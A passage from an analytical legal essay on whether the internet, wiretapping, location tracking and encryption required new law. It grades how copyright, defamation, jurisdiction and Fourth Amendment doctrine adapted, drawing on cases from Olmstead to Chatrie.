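The video levy probably failed because the makers of video recorders had little to gain from a deal after Sony won in January 1984. They already had the right to sell their machines, and their millions of customers would have resented a levy. The piano makers and cable companies had also won their cases, but they agreed to pay, probably because they still wanted something. The smaller piano makers needed protection from Aeolian, and the cable companies wanted regulators to let them import more signals.

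## Did the internet need its own law?

The machines in the copyright cases each caused trouble in one field of law. In the mid-1990s, a number of lawyers thought the internet would cause trouble in nearly every field at once, because people could publish, trade and libel each other without knowing what country the other party was in. Some concluded that the internet needed its own law, while others thought ordinary law would be enough. The main texts in this dispute date from the late 1990s, long enough ago to judge who was right.

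### The dispute

On February 8, 1996, President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. One part of it, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to put indecent material where children could find it online. The same day, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no means of enforcement that people there had reason to fear. He argued that their "legal concepts of property, expression, identity, movement, and context" did not apply, because those concepts were based on matter and cyberspace had none. He expected people online to govern themselves through ethics and enlightened self-interest.

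Johnson and Post (1996) made a more careful case in *Law And Borders*. They gave four reasons why law follows borders. A government can only punish people within its reach. What people do mostly affects those nearby, so a sign over a restaurant in Rio de Janeiro has no effect on trade in Oslo. People accept laws they had some say in, and travellers who reach a border know the rules are about to change. Johnson and Post argued that none of this holds online, where a page stored in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a page stored in Belgium does.

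Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place. Users and system operators would write its rules, and operators would enforce them by banishing offenders. Their precedent was the law merchant, which medieval traders developed because the local lord's law was mainly about land. States would defer to the new law unless their vital interests were at stake, much as they let churches and stock exchanges run their own affairs. They also predicted that attempts to control information at national borders would probably fail in any country that wanted to take part in world trade, and that banking and securities regulators would probably lose their fight to impose local rules.

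Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a Chicago conference on cyberspace law that the subject was hardly a field of its own. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he recalled a dean who was proud that his law school had no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve horse sales or people kicked by horses, but a student who read only the kicking cases would learn little about accident law. Easterbrook advised developing sound general rules and then applying them to computer networks. He pointed out that lawyers still had not worked out what to do about photocopiers, so they had little chance with something that changed much faster.

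Easterbrook called his own predictions about cyberspace "worthless", but his advice makes sense only if general rules can handle it. He still supported a proposal to amend the Copyright Act so that owners clearly controlled electronic transmission of their works, and he wanted proper property rights in domain names. On the five-grade scale, his position implies grades of 0 to 2. Johnson and Post's position implies repeated 4s, because territorial law would no longer govern what people do online.

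Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argued that law is only one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, prices and architecture, his term for the way the world is built. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, pay for advertisements against it, tax cigarettes, or order manufacturers to remove the nicotine. Online, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that make some actions possible and others impossible. A child who couldn't easily pass for an adult in a shop could do so on a website, because browsers at the time gave no sign of a visitor's age.

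People had written the internet's code, so a government could make them change it. Lessig imagined a law requiring browsers to have a children's mode that would alert every site to block adult material. Two companies made 90% of browsers, and they were too prominent to hide. He therefore predicted that states would be able to govern online behaviour, most effectively by regulating code and the firms that produce it.

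Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* called people like Johnson and Post "regulation skeptics" and separated their claim that territorial law could not work online from their claim that it should not apply there. Only the first claim can be tested against the historical record.

### Contracts and signatures

Old statutes require some contracts, such as sales of land, to be in writing and signed. Businesses worried that an email or a click would not meet this requirement. Easterbrook also reports that a federal working group feared courts would refuse to enforce standard terms that online buyers had no chance to negotiate. That complaint is fairly mild, and this pair only just meets the inclusion test.

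Easterbrook thought the working group was wrong, because a seller sets the terms of a contract just as it sets the size of a computer's disk, and buyers can weigh both against the price. In June 1996 he applied this view as a judge in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, enforcing a licence that software buyers could read only after opening the box. Other courts have since refused to enforce online terms that users had no reasonable chance to notice, also applying an ordinary rule of contract.

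The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Congress passed the ESIGN Act in 2000. Both provide that a court may not deny effect to a contract or signature merely because it is electronic, but neither changes what makes a promise binding. Both exclude some documents, including wills, and ESIGN adds safeguards for consumers who agree to receive legal notices electronically.

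This pair is graded 2, Amended, rather than 3 because the two statutes, though they stand on their own, only widen what counts as writing and signing under the old rule. Even that may not have been strictly necessary, since the Massachusetts court reasoned from telegrams to email. For contracts, Easterbrook was right that the internet did not need its own law.

### Jurisdiction across borders

Johnson and Post criticised Minnesota's attorney general for claiming power over a gambling site based elsewhere just because Minnesotans could open it. They warned that Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies on the same basis.

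In *State v. Granite Gate Resorts* (1997), a Minnesota appeals court allowed the state attorney general's suit against a Nevada company that was promoting an online betting service. The court applied the ordinary test, established by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1945, of whether a defendant has enough contact with a state to make a lawsuit there fair. The same year, a federal judge in Pennsylvania suggested a special test based on how interactive a website was. Many courts used it for a while, then gradually returned to the ordinary test. The grade is 0 (Applied), though giving more weight to the website test could make it a 1.

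Other countries did much the same. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block people in France from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), Australia's highest court let a Melbourne businessman sue at home over an article on an American website, because the article was published wherever someone downloaded it. Johnson and Post had wanted courts to treat such an article as published only "on the Net". They correctly predicted that territorial law would expose a publisher to the laws of many countries at once, but the approach did not collapse as a result, as they had expected.

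States kept control largely because companies have offices, bank accounts and customers that a court can reach. Code also helped, as Lessig expected. Experts told the Paris court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its French visitors from their internet addresses. Johnson and Post, Barlow and Easterbrook all underestimated China. Barlow thought guard posts at the frontiers of cyberspace would work only for "a small time", and even Easterbrook believed China would have to follow the international consensus to get access to the network. China built an extensive system of filters and still became the world's largest exporter.

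Johnson and Post did better on domain names, their main example. They expected a global system with its own rules and dispute process, and something like it appeared. ICANN, a private body, took over the management of domain names in 1998. Since 1999 its dispute procedure has let trademark owners anywhere recover a name from someone who registered it in bad faith, though the loser can still go to a national court.

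### Limits on speech

Barlow's immediate complaint was with the Communications Decency Act, under which, he wrote, swearing online could bring a $250,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the act's restrictions on indecency in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The government had relied on cases that let it restrict indecent broadcasts. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that those cases rested on the scarcity of frequencies and the risk of a broadcast taking listeners by surprise, and that neither applied to the internet. So the Court used the strict test that protects books and newspapers. Websites had no affordable way to check visitors' ages, so the act would have silenced much lawful speech between adults.

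The grade is 0 because the Court applied existing First Amendment doctrine to a new medium and refused to create a weaker version for it. Barlow got the result he wanted, but from the constitution of a government whose authority he had just rejected. The ruling also supports Easterbrook's position.

Lessig thought Congress could succeed if it drafted more carefully. A second federal law on the subject, from 1998, never took effect. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify their visitors' ages. The Court used a more lenient test than in *Reno*, which could make this pair a 1. Texas put the burden on sites rather than browsers, but Lessig was broadly right that a state could solve the problem by making companies change how their systems work.

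### Liability for users' posts

Under the common law, a newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is liable for it, just as the writer is. A bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that what it sold was defamatory. In the 1990s, courts had to decide which of these an online service resembled.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a New York federal judge treated CompuServe like a newsstand. An outside firm supplied a gossip newsletter called *Rumorville* to one of CompuServe's forums, and a competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements about him and his business. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it was posted. It won because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

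In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge treated an online service like a newspaper. An anonymous user of a Prodigy bulletin board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words and appointed board leaders to enforce its guidelines. The judge ruled that this control made Prodigy a publisher and therefore liable for what users posted. The ruling exposed services that moderated their boards to more legal risk than services that didn't.

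Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, writes that most platforms responded to the lawsuits by removing nothing, while a minority removed anything that might offend anyone. This is probably an exaggeration, since Congress overturned the Prodigy ruling in less than nine months, but the lawsuits did give platforms a reason to do one or the other.

Congress did this in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the same legislation that Barlow had denounced, and *Reno* left that section in force. The central sentence of section 230, which is 26 words long, provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted. The user who wrote the post remains liable for it. Another provision protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

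The sentence mentions publishers but not distributors, so Kenneth Zeran argued that the newsstand rule had survived. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and gave Zeran's telephone number. He had nothing to do with the advertisements, but at the worst point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to America Online, more advertisements appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly.

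In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had complained. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed this reading, which went well beyond undoing the Prodigy ruling.

This pair gets a 4, Replaced. Before 1996, a service's liability for its users' defamatory posts depended, under common law, on its editorial control or knowledge. After *Zeran*, neither mattered. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking, but they don't restore either common law rule for defamation. The best argument for a 2 is that section 230 is only an exception to defamation law, which still applies to authors and printed newspapers. The grade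 is higher because neither common law rule still governs an online service's liability for a user's defamatory post, whereas the landowner's old rule still applied to the air just above his roof. A 2 would remove this pair from the structural rewrites under both definitions, so more depends on this grade than on any other so far.

Easterbrook's approach would have left the courts to decide whether to treat an online service like a newspaper or a newsstand. Johnson and Post had called for special rules on online defamation, and Section 230 was one, although they had proposed giving the victim a right of reply. Section 230 also let the operators of each service decide what users could say there, which is close to the deference Johnson and Post recommended, but the rule came from Congress, the legislature of a territorial state.

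Section 230 is still in force in late 2026, but it protects companies less than it used to. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complains that courts have been gradually weakening it for several years. Some courts have let people sue over an app's design or its algorithm's recommendations, reasoning that these are the company's own doing. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *California v. Meta* that section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under section 230 therefore can't appeal immediately and may have to go through a trial first. Cope (2026), writing for Barlow's old organisation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that the ruling will hurt services of every size.

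Critics and defenders disagree about who benefits from the law. Doctorow thinks it mainly protects small forums, since Meta can afford the moderators and lawyers it would need if the law were repealed. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg has repeatedly called for repeal. *Beyond Instrumentalism* (Pasquale and Cockfield, 2018), by contrast, describes an "extraordinary rise of legal immunities" for online companies and suggests that a series of decisions, each perhaps correct, has helped give a few firms enormous power. The recent rulings do not change the grade, because a service is still not liable merely for carrying a user's defamatory words. But if courts come to treat most of what a platform does as its own conduct, ordinary accident law will govern much of this area again.

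### Online copyright

Section 230 does not cover copyright, which Congress addressed separately in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Johnson and Post had pointed out that viewing a file on a computer requires copying it, so a simple ban on copying would have perverse results online. They wanted new doctrines for works on the internet, but Congress made a more modest change and left the basic rights alone.

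Under the act's safe harbour, internet companies owe no damages for their users' infringement if they meet certain conditions. A company that hosts files must promptly remove a file when the copyright owner sends a proper notice. If the user objects, the host restores the file unless the owner sues. The company must also have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The duty to remove material after notice is roughly the newsstand rule that Zeran had asked for.

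The act also banned people from breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works and from supplying tools to break them. A person can violate this ban without infringing any copyright, for example by unlocking a film for what would otherwise be fair use. Officials consider requests for exemptions every three years.

The safe harbour did not protect Napster. From 1999 its software let people copy music from each other's computers, using a central index that Napster ran. The company relied on the rule from the Betamax case that it is lawful to sell a machine with substantial lawful uses. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that this rule didn't excuse a company that knew about particular infringing files on its system and failed to block them. Napster shut down that summer.

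Napster's successors had no central index, so they could not see which files people were sharing, and lower courts ruled for them under the Betamax rule. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a company that actively encourages infringement is liable even if its product also has lawful uses. Grokster and another company had advertised to former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and made more money as use of their software grew.

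Record companies then turned to internet providers. They sued Cox, which had about six million subscribers, in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over two years, a monitoring company had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement on its network. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox claimed, however, that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

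On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. To prove intent, the copyright owner must show either that the provider encouraged infringement, as Grokster had, or that the service had no substantial lawful use. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about infringement is not enough. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the ruling seems to reject a test that courts had used for over fifty years. It also undermines much of the reasoning against Napster.

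Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, because it had not meant to help anyone infringe, but objected that the majority had condemned the safe harbour to "obsolescence". She reasoned that internet providers would not bother to cut off repeat infringers if they no longer faced the liability that the safe harbour protects them from. Thomas answered that the 1998 act only created defences and did not make anyone liable. Cotropia and Gibson think the majority opinion "mischaracterizes precedent", but warn its critics not to miss the larger picture (*Getting Online Copyright Right*, 2026).

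Online copyright would score 2 on the safe harbour alone, since Congress added an exception to existing liability. The ban on breaking digital locks is more like the law on digital audio tape, because it has its own remedies and applies even where nobody infringes copyright. The two rules together therefore score 3 (Supplemented). Choosing 3 over 2 affects the count on the broad definition.

This history partly supports everyone in the dispute except Barlow. Courts borrowed a rule from patent law for the video recorder, and it has survived several generations of file-sharing, much as Easterbrook would have advised. He also hoped that files would carry their own instructions about copying and payment. The ban on breaking digital locks gave such instructions legal force, a clear example of law and code working together as Lessig described. Johnson and Post were right that online copying would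 need some special rules, but those rules are a small addition to the old law.

### The European path

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, compares several technologies, including the internet and drones, across different countries and periods, and finds too much variation to conclude that a technology's own features force the law to change. If they did, Jones argues, the same sequence should appear wherever people adopted the technology.

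Liability for users' posts is a good example. An EU directive of 2000 protected hosts only while they did not know about illegal material, or if they removed it promptly once they did. That is much closer to *Cubby* than to *Zeran*. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept that rule and added regulation. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain their decisions to remove posts. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. National defamation laws still apply. The European pair therefore scores 3 and, unlike the American pair, counts as absorption on the strict definition.

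Europe has also gone further than the United States on personal data. Lessig worried in 1999 that websites could track people without their noticing, and the United States still has no general federal privacy statute. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995, before most Europeans had used the web. The directive built on national laws dating back to the 1970s, when people feared government computers. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since 2018. It is a dedicated regime enforced by specialised agencies, which makes it another 3, but the internet only partly explains it because this body of law is older than the web. The regulation also covers companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods to people there or track their behaviour, a far broader claim of jurisdiction than Minnesota's over a gambling site.

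## How did the law respond to wiretaps, location tracking and encryption?

Most disputes over copying and the internet were between private parties. In the law of searches, the government is itself a party, because the police want to use a new technology or stop criminals from hiding behind one. The main American rule is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans "unreasonable searches and seizures". The police normally need a warrant to search a home. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may search. If the police break these rules, a court can often exclude what they found from the trial. These rules apply only if the police conducted a "search", so arguments about new surveillance tools are mostly about what counts as one.

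### Wiretaps

Roy Olmstead smuggled whiskey from Canada to Seattle during Prohibition and ran much of the business by telephone. Federal agents climbed telephone poles in the streets outside his home and offices and listened to the calls. According to *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011), his was the first reported criminal case in which federal agents tapped telephones to gather evidence.

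In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal agents' wiretaps were not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the telephone wires were no more part of Olmstead's house than the highways they ran along. He added that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that when the amendment was adopted, the government could get hold of private papers only by breaking in, but science had since given it subtler methods. He warned against letting constitutional protections become "impotent and lifeless formulas". Brandeis thought a generous reading of the amendment could deal with wiretaps, so his complaint was about the law as the majority had left it. That complaint is enough to meet the inclusion test. In 1967 a presidential commission on crime went further, calling the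 state of wiretapping law intolerable for both privacy and law enforcement.

Congress took up Taft's suggestion in 1934 with a statute that forbade anyone to intercept a call and divulge its contents without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court applied it to federal agents three years later. Agents kept tapping lines, because the Justice Department decided that they could do so as long as nobody outside the government learned what they heard. Many state courts also continued to admit wiretap evidence. For hidden microphones, the outcome depended on whether the device physically intruded into the premises. The Court allowed a device that agents held against a wall in 1942, but rejected one in 1961 because its spike touched a heating duct.

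The Court overruled *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents had put a microphone on a public telephone booth that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. The Court held that recording him was a search even though the agents had not entered the booth, and said that reading the Constitution more narrowly would mean ignoring the "vital role" of the public telephone in private communication. In a concurring opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed the test that courts still use, under which the police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

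Six months later, Congress passed a wiretap statute as part of a large crime bill. Under the 1968 act, investigators need a judge's order, which they can get only for listed crimes and only after showing that ordinary methods have failed or probably would fail. An order lasts at most 30 days. Agents must avoid listening to irrelevant calls, and the target must eventually be told about the tap. The act also made private wiretapping a crime.

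The wiretap law covered voices, which left email and other data in doubt. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the police need no warrant to record the numbers a person dials, because the caller has already given them to the telephone company. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the wiretap rules to data in transit and required a court order, though one that is easy to get, for recording dialled numbers. For stored email, it required a warrant only if the message was no more than 180 days old. Storage was expensive in 1986, and a message left on a server for longer than that seemed abandoned. The limit made little sense once people routinely kept old email, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email regardless of age. The House voted 419–0 in 2016 to add that requirement to the statute,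 but the bill died in the Senate.

The pairing of wiretaps with the ban on unreasonable searches gets a 3, Supplemented, because the 1968 act has its own procedures, offences and remedies, and the Fourth Amendment still applies. *Katz* alone would make it a 1, since the Court widened the old test for a search and a physical intrusion still counts as one. A 4 is arguable because the Court stopped requiring a physical intrusion.

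### The thirty-nine years

A grade records where the law ended up, not how long it took to get there. Thirty-nine years passed between *Olmstead* and *Katz*. In 1920 only about a third of American homes had a telephone, usually on a line shared with other families, so the first ruling may not have seemed to matter much. By 1967 the telephone had replaced many private meetings and letters, and during those years the Constitution did not protect calls from wiretaps that involved no trespass. Someone grading the case in 1950 would have found courts applying an old constitutional rule unchanged and the government largely getting around a federal statute, and would still have graded it as absorption.

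It is therefore hard to call the law's adaptation to wiretapping a success without adding that two generations of telephone users saw little of the benefit. This delay also matters for forecasting, because a base rate of final outcomes isn't enough to predict what the law will look like ten years after a technology arrives.

Kerr blames the delay on the Court's haste. He thinks the Court would probably have reached the result in *Katz* much sooner if it had not ruled wrongly in 1928, when telephone surveillance was new. He says the Court should usually wait until a technology and its uses have stabilized. He expects Congress to write more flexible protections in the meantime, but to lose interest if judges intervene.

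The history only partly supports this. Congress legislated after the Court refused protection in 1928, and again after it refused protection for dialled numbers. But it passed the most important of these statutes just after the Court had ruled in favour of privacy. Waiting for Congress also leaves a surveillance method unregulated unless Congress acts, and the 1934 statute was a weak substitute for the protection the Court had refused.

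### Location tracking

In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed the police to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with a radio beeper, reasoning that anyone could have watched it on public roads. It said different principles might apply if the government could ever track anybody it liked. The following year it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search.

GPS made continuous tracking cheap. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators had attached a GPS device to a suspected drug dealer's car and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices ruled against the government, but for different reasons. Five relied on the physical trespass on the car, and an overlapping group of five thought that tracking someone for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even without a trespass.

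Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business, such as cheques deposited at a bank or numbers dialled through a telephone company. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that this approach was "ill suited to the digital age", in which people reveal a great deal about themselves to companies while doing ordinary tasks.

The Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Detectives investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had ordered telephone companies to hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The records located him an average of 101 times a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining at least seven days of these records was a search. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

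That question arose again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, for more than 500 million users. Google first gave the police anonymous data on the 19 devices within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The officers wanted more data on all 19, but Google insisted that they narrow the list. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine devices, including trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Finally, it gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

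On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even a short record could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the Fourth Amendment had never depended on how much the police learned. In *Katz*, they had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the service on. Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

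The Court left the question of whether the warrant was valid to the federal appeals court in Richmond, which has since scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. The ruling also came too late to affect the method police used to find him, because in July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

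Justice Samuel Alito predicted in dissent that the decision would cause an "upheaval" in Fourth Amendment law. He asked whether the police would now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and why bank records, which can be just as revealing, should remain unprotected. That is a fair criticism of where the Court drew the line, but it doesn't show that the old rule is gone, since the majority kept Harlan's 1967 test and left the bank and telephone precedents standing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who also dissented, would have gone much further by replacing that test with one based on property.

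This pair, location tracking and the ban on unreasonable searches, is graded 1, Reinterpreted. Congress has passed no general statute on location tracking. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Jason Chaffetz introduced bills in 2011 that would have required a warrant for location data, and reintroduced them in later years, but none passed. Some states did pass such laws, including Montana in 2013 and California in 2015. Those laws would justify a higher grade if the pair were about state law, as the landowner's claim against aircraft largely was, but they do not change the federal constitutional rule. If the Court later applies *Chatrie* to every record a company holds, the third-party doctrine could become a separate pair graded 4.

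### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, mainly armies and spies used it, and the United States controlled its export as it controlled weapons, requiring exporters to get a licence from the State Department. By the early 1990s ordinary companies wanted encryption for banking and email, and anyone with a modem could send the software abroad.

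Under the rule, the State Department decided in 1994 that the engineer Phil Karn could export a book containing printed encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free email encryption program, PGP, spread overseas, then dropped the case in 1996. Software companies argued that the controls were unworkable because foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere, a complaint that meets the inclusion test.

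Two academics challenged the controls as limits on free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. He won in a federal trial court and again in an appeals court in May 1999. The appeals court held, two to one, that the source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it, but it withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and never issued another. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost at trial but persuaded a different appeals court in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. By then the government had changed the rules, so that court did not decide whether the old ones had been constitutional.

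The United States loosened its export controls on encryption in steps. At the end of 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with civilian and military uses. Companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a key of the permitted strength in under three days, which made the limit difficult to defend. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped the limit for most consumer products. Companies could sell them to most of the world after a single technical review, and people could post source code freely if they notified the government.

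Encryption and export controls score 2, Amended. Officials made the changes, but they used powers that Congress had given them, and the result was a very wide exception within existing export law. The case for a 4 is that another set of rules replaced the weapons rules for commercial encryption. A 2 fits slightly better because military encryption is still on the weapons list and some commercial exports still need a licence, much as landowners kept the air just above their roofs. The choice is close, and it affects both definitions. It is also unclear how much credit the courts deserve, because *Bernstein* put pressure on the government but so did the software industry, and no final judgment forced the change.

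### Access to encrypted messages

The export dispute was partly about keeping foreign communications readable. At home, the government feared that encryption would make lawful wiretaps useless. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, wanted new legislation. He told Congress in 1997 that widespread encryption would devastate the police's ability to fight crime unless they had a way to recover the keys.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced its first proposal, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and listen. Using the chip was voluntary. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the part of the design that let investigators identify the key. Few buyers outside the government bought the chip, and within a few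 years the plan had failed.

New digital equipment was making wiretaps harder, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone carriers to build networks that the police could wiretap. But a carrier did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it had supplied the encryption and could undo it. In 1997 a House committee approved a much more drastic bill, which would have banned the sale of encryption products in the United States from 2000 unless they gave the authorities immediate access. The full House never voted on it.

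The dispute returned after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not the passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators try passcodes without the phone erasing itself. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders to make their other orders effective. Apple refused. The day before a hearing in March, the government said an outside party might be able to open the phone, and it soon dropped the case. Meanwhile, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused to issue a similar order for another iPhone, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such a power but had not done so. Two senators circulated a bill that would have required companies to make encrypted data readable on a court's order, but it also failed.

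Other governments have kept trying to gain access to encrypted data. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad, under a 2016 surveillance law. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the order. American officials announced in August that Britain had backed down, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new order limited to British users. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could require messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. The Commission has also been looking for ways to give the police lawful access to encrypted data, and planned a technology roadmap for 2026.

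In the 1990s the American government assumed that its controls on encryption could survive the spread of personal computers. They mostly did not, and strong encryption is now standard in phones and browsers. Freeh's claim that encryption would end effective wiretapping described the technology much better than it predicted the effect on law enforcement. American judges authorised 976 wiretaps in 1993 and 3,225 in 2019. The federal courts' annual reports first recorded wiretaps defeated by encryption in 2012, when there were four, and by 2019 there were hundreds. Even that count understates the problem, because the police are unlikely to seek a wiretap on a service they know they can't read. They have compensated with location records, backups and tools for breaking into phones. In late 2024, after Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks, including systems that carriers used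 for lawful wiretaps, federal officials were advising people to use encrypted messages.

The abandoned American proposals would probably have scored a 3 if Congress had enacted them. Wiretap powers and encryption could count as a separate pair with a score of 0, since Congress left the law alone. The count omits this pair to avoid counting one political fight as two absorptions, so it slightly understates how often old law survived.

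### Does the law restore an old balance?

Fourth Amendment rules can look arbitrary. The police need a warrant to search a house but often not a car, and to listen to a telephone call but not to record the number dialed. Kerr argues that most of these rules follow a pattern he calls equilibrium-adjustment. To restore the earlier balance between the police and the public, courts tighten the law when a new tool gives the police much more power and loosen it when the tool gives criminals an advantage.

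Courts loosened the rules for searching cars, for example, because criminals could drive evidence away before the police got a warrant. The police could search a car without one if they had probable cause. Telephones helped both criminals and the police. Conspirators no longer had to travel to meet, so the police could no longer watch them come and go. On Kerr's account, *Katz* protects what is said on a call, as the law had protected a private meeting. *Smith* lets the police collect the number dialed without a warrant, just as they had been free to watch the journey to the meeting.

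This explains the eventual law of wiretaps well, but not *Olmstead*, which left a new police power without a constitutional limit for 39 years. Because Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the balance, and takes no position on how often they succeed, the theory is more plausible as history but less useful for forecasting.

On location tracking, the Supreme Court's reasoning is close to Kerr's. In *Chatrie*, it repeated its aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment. But Kerr supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), arguing that there had probably been no search, because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The Court disagreed, although it accepted his point that the case should not depend on how short the record was.

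The theory's author and the Court can reach opposite results, probably because it is hard to decide what the old balance was. Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two was a search when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without a warrant. The majority answered that no officer could have gone back in time to tail everyone who had been near the credit union. Both compare the digital search with what police could do in the past, and the theory doesn't specify which comparison to use.

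Encryption fits the theory worst. It helps criminals evade detection, so the theory predicts that courts would loosen the law. In 2016 the Supreme Court approved a procedural change that lets judges authorise remote searches of computers whose location someone has hidden. But the courts did not give the police a general power to make companies break their own encryption, and they have divided over whether suspects must reveal their passcodes. A defender of the theory could rightly reply that it concerns only the Fourth Amendment, which was not the obstacle, because police with a warrant already had permission to read the messages and lacked only the ability. That reply, however, limits the theory to cases where a change in search doctrine could restore the balance.

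The law professor Christopher Slobogin objected that equilibrium-adjustment was just originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption, and shared its faults. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that his theory is about maintaining the status quo. These differ, since a judge can try to preserve the balance of 1960 without asking what anyone thought in 1791. But the status quo can change over time. In 2001 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before pointing a heat sensor at a home, at least while the public did not generally use such devices. Within a decade, as Kerr points out, people could buy one for about $50, and it was no longer clear that the police needed the warrant.

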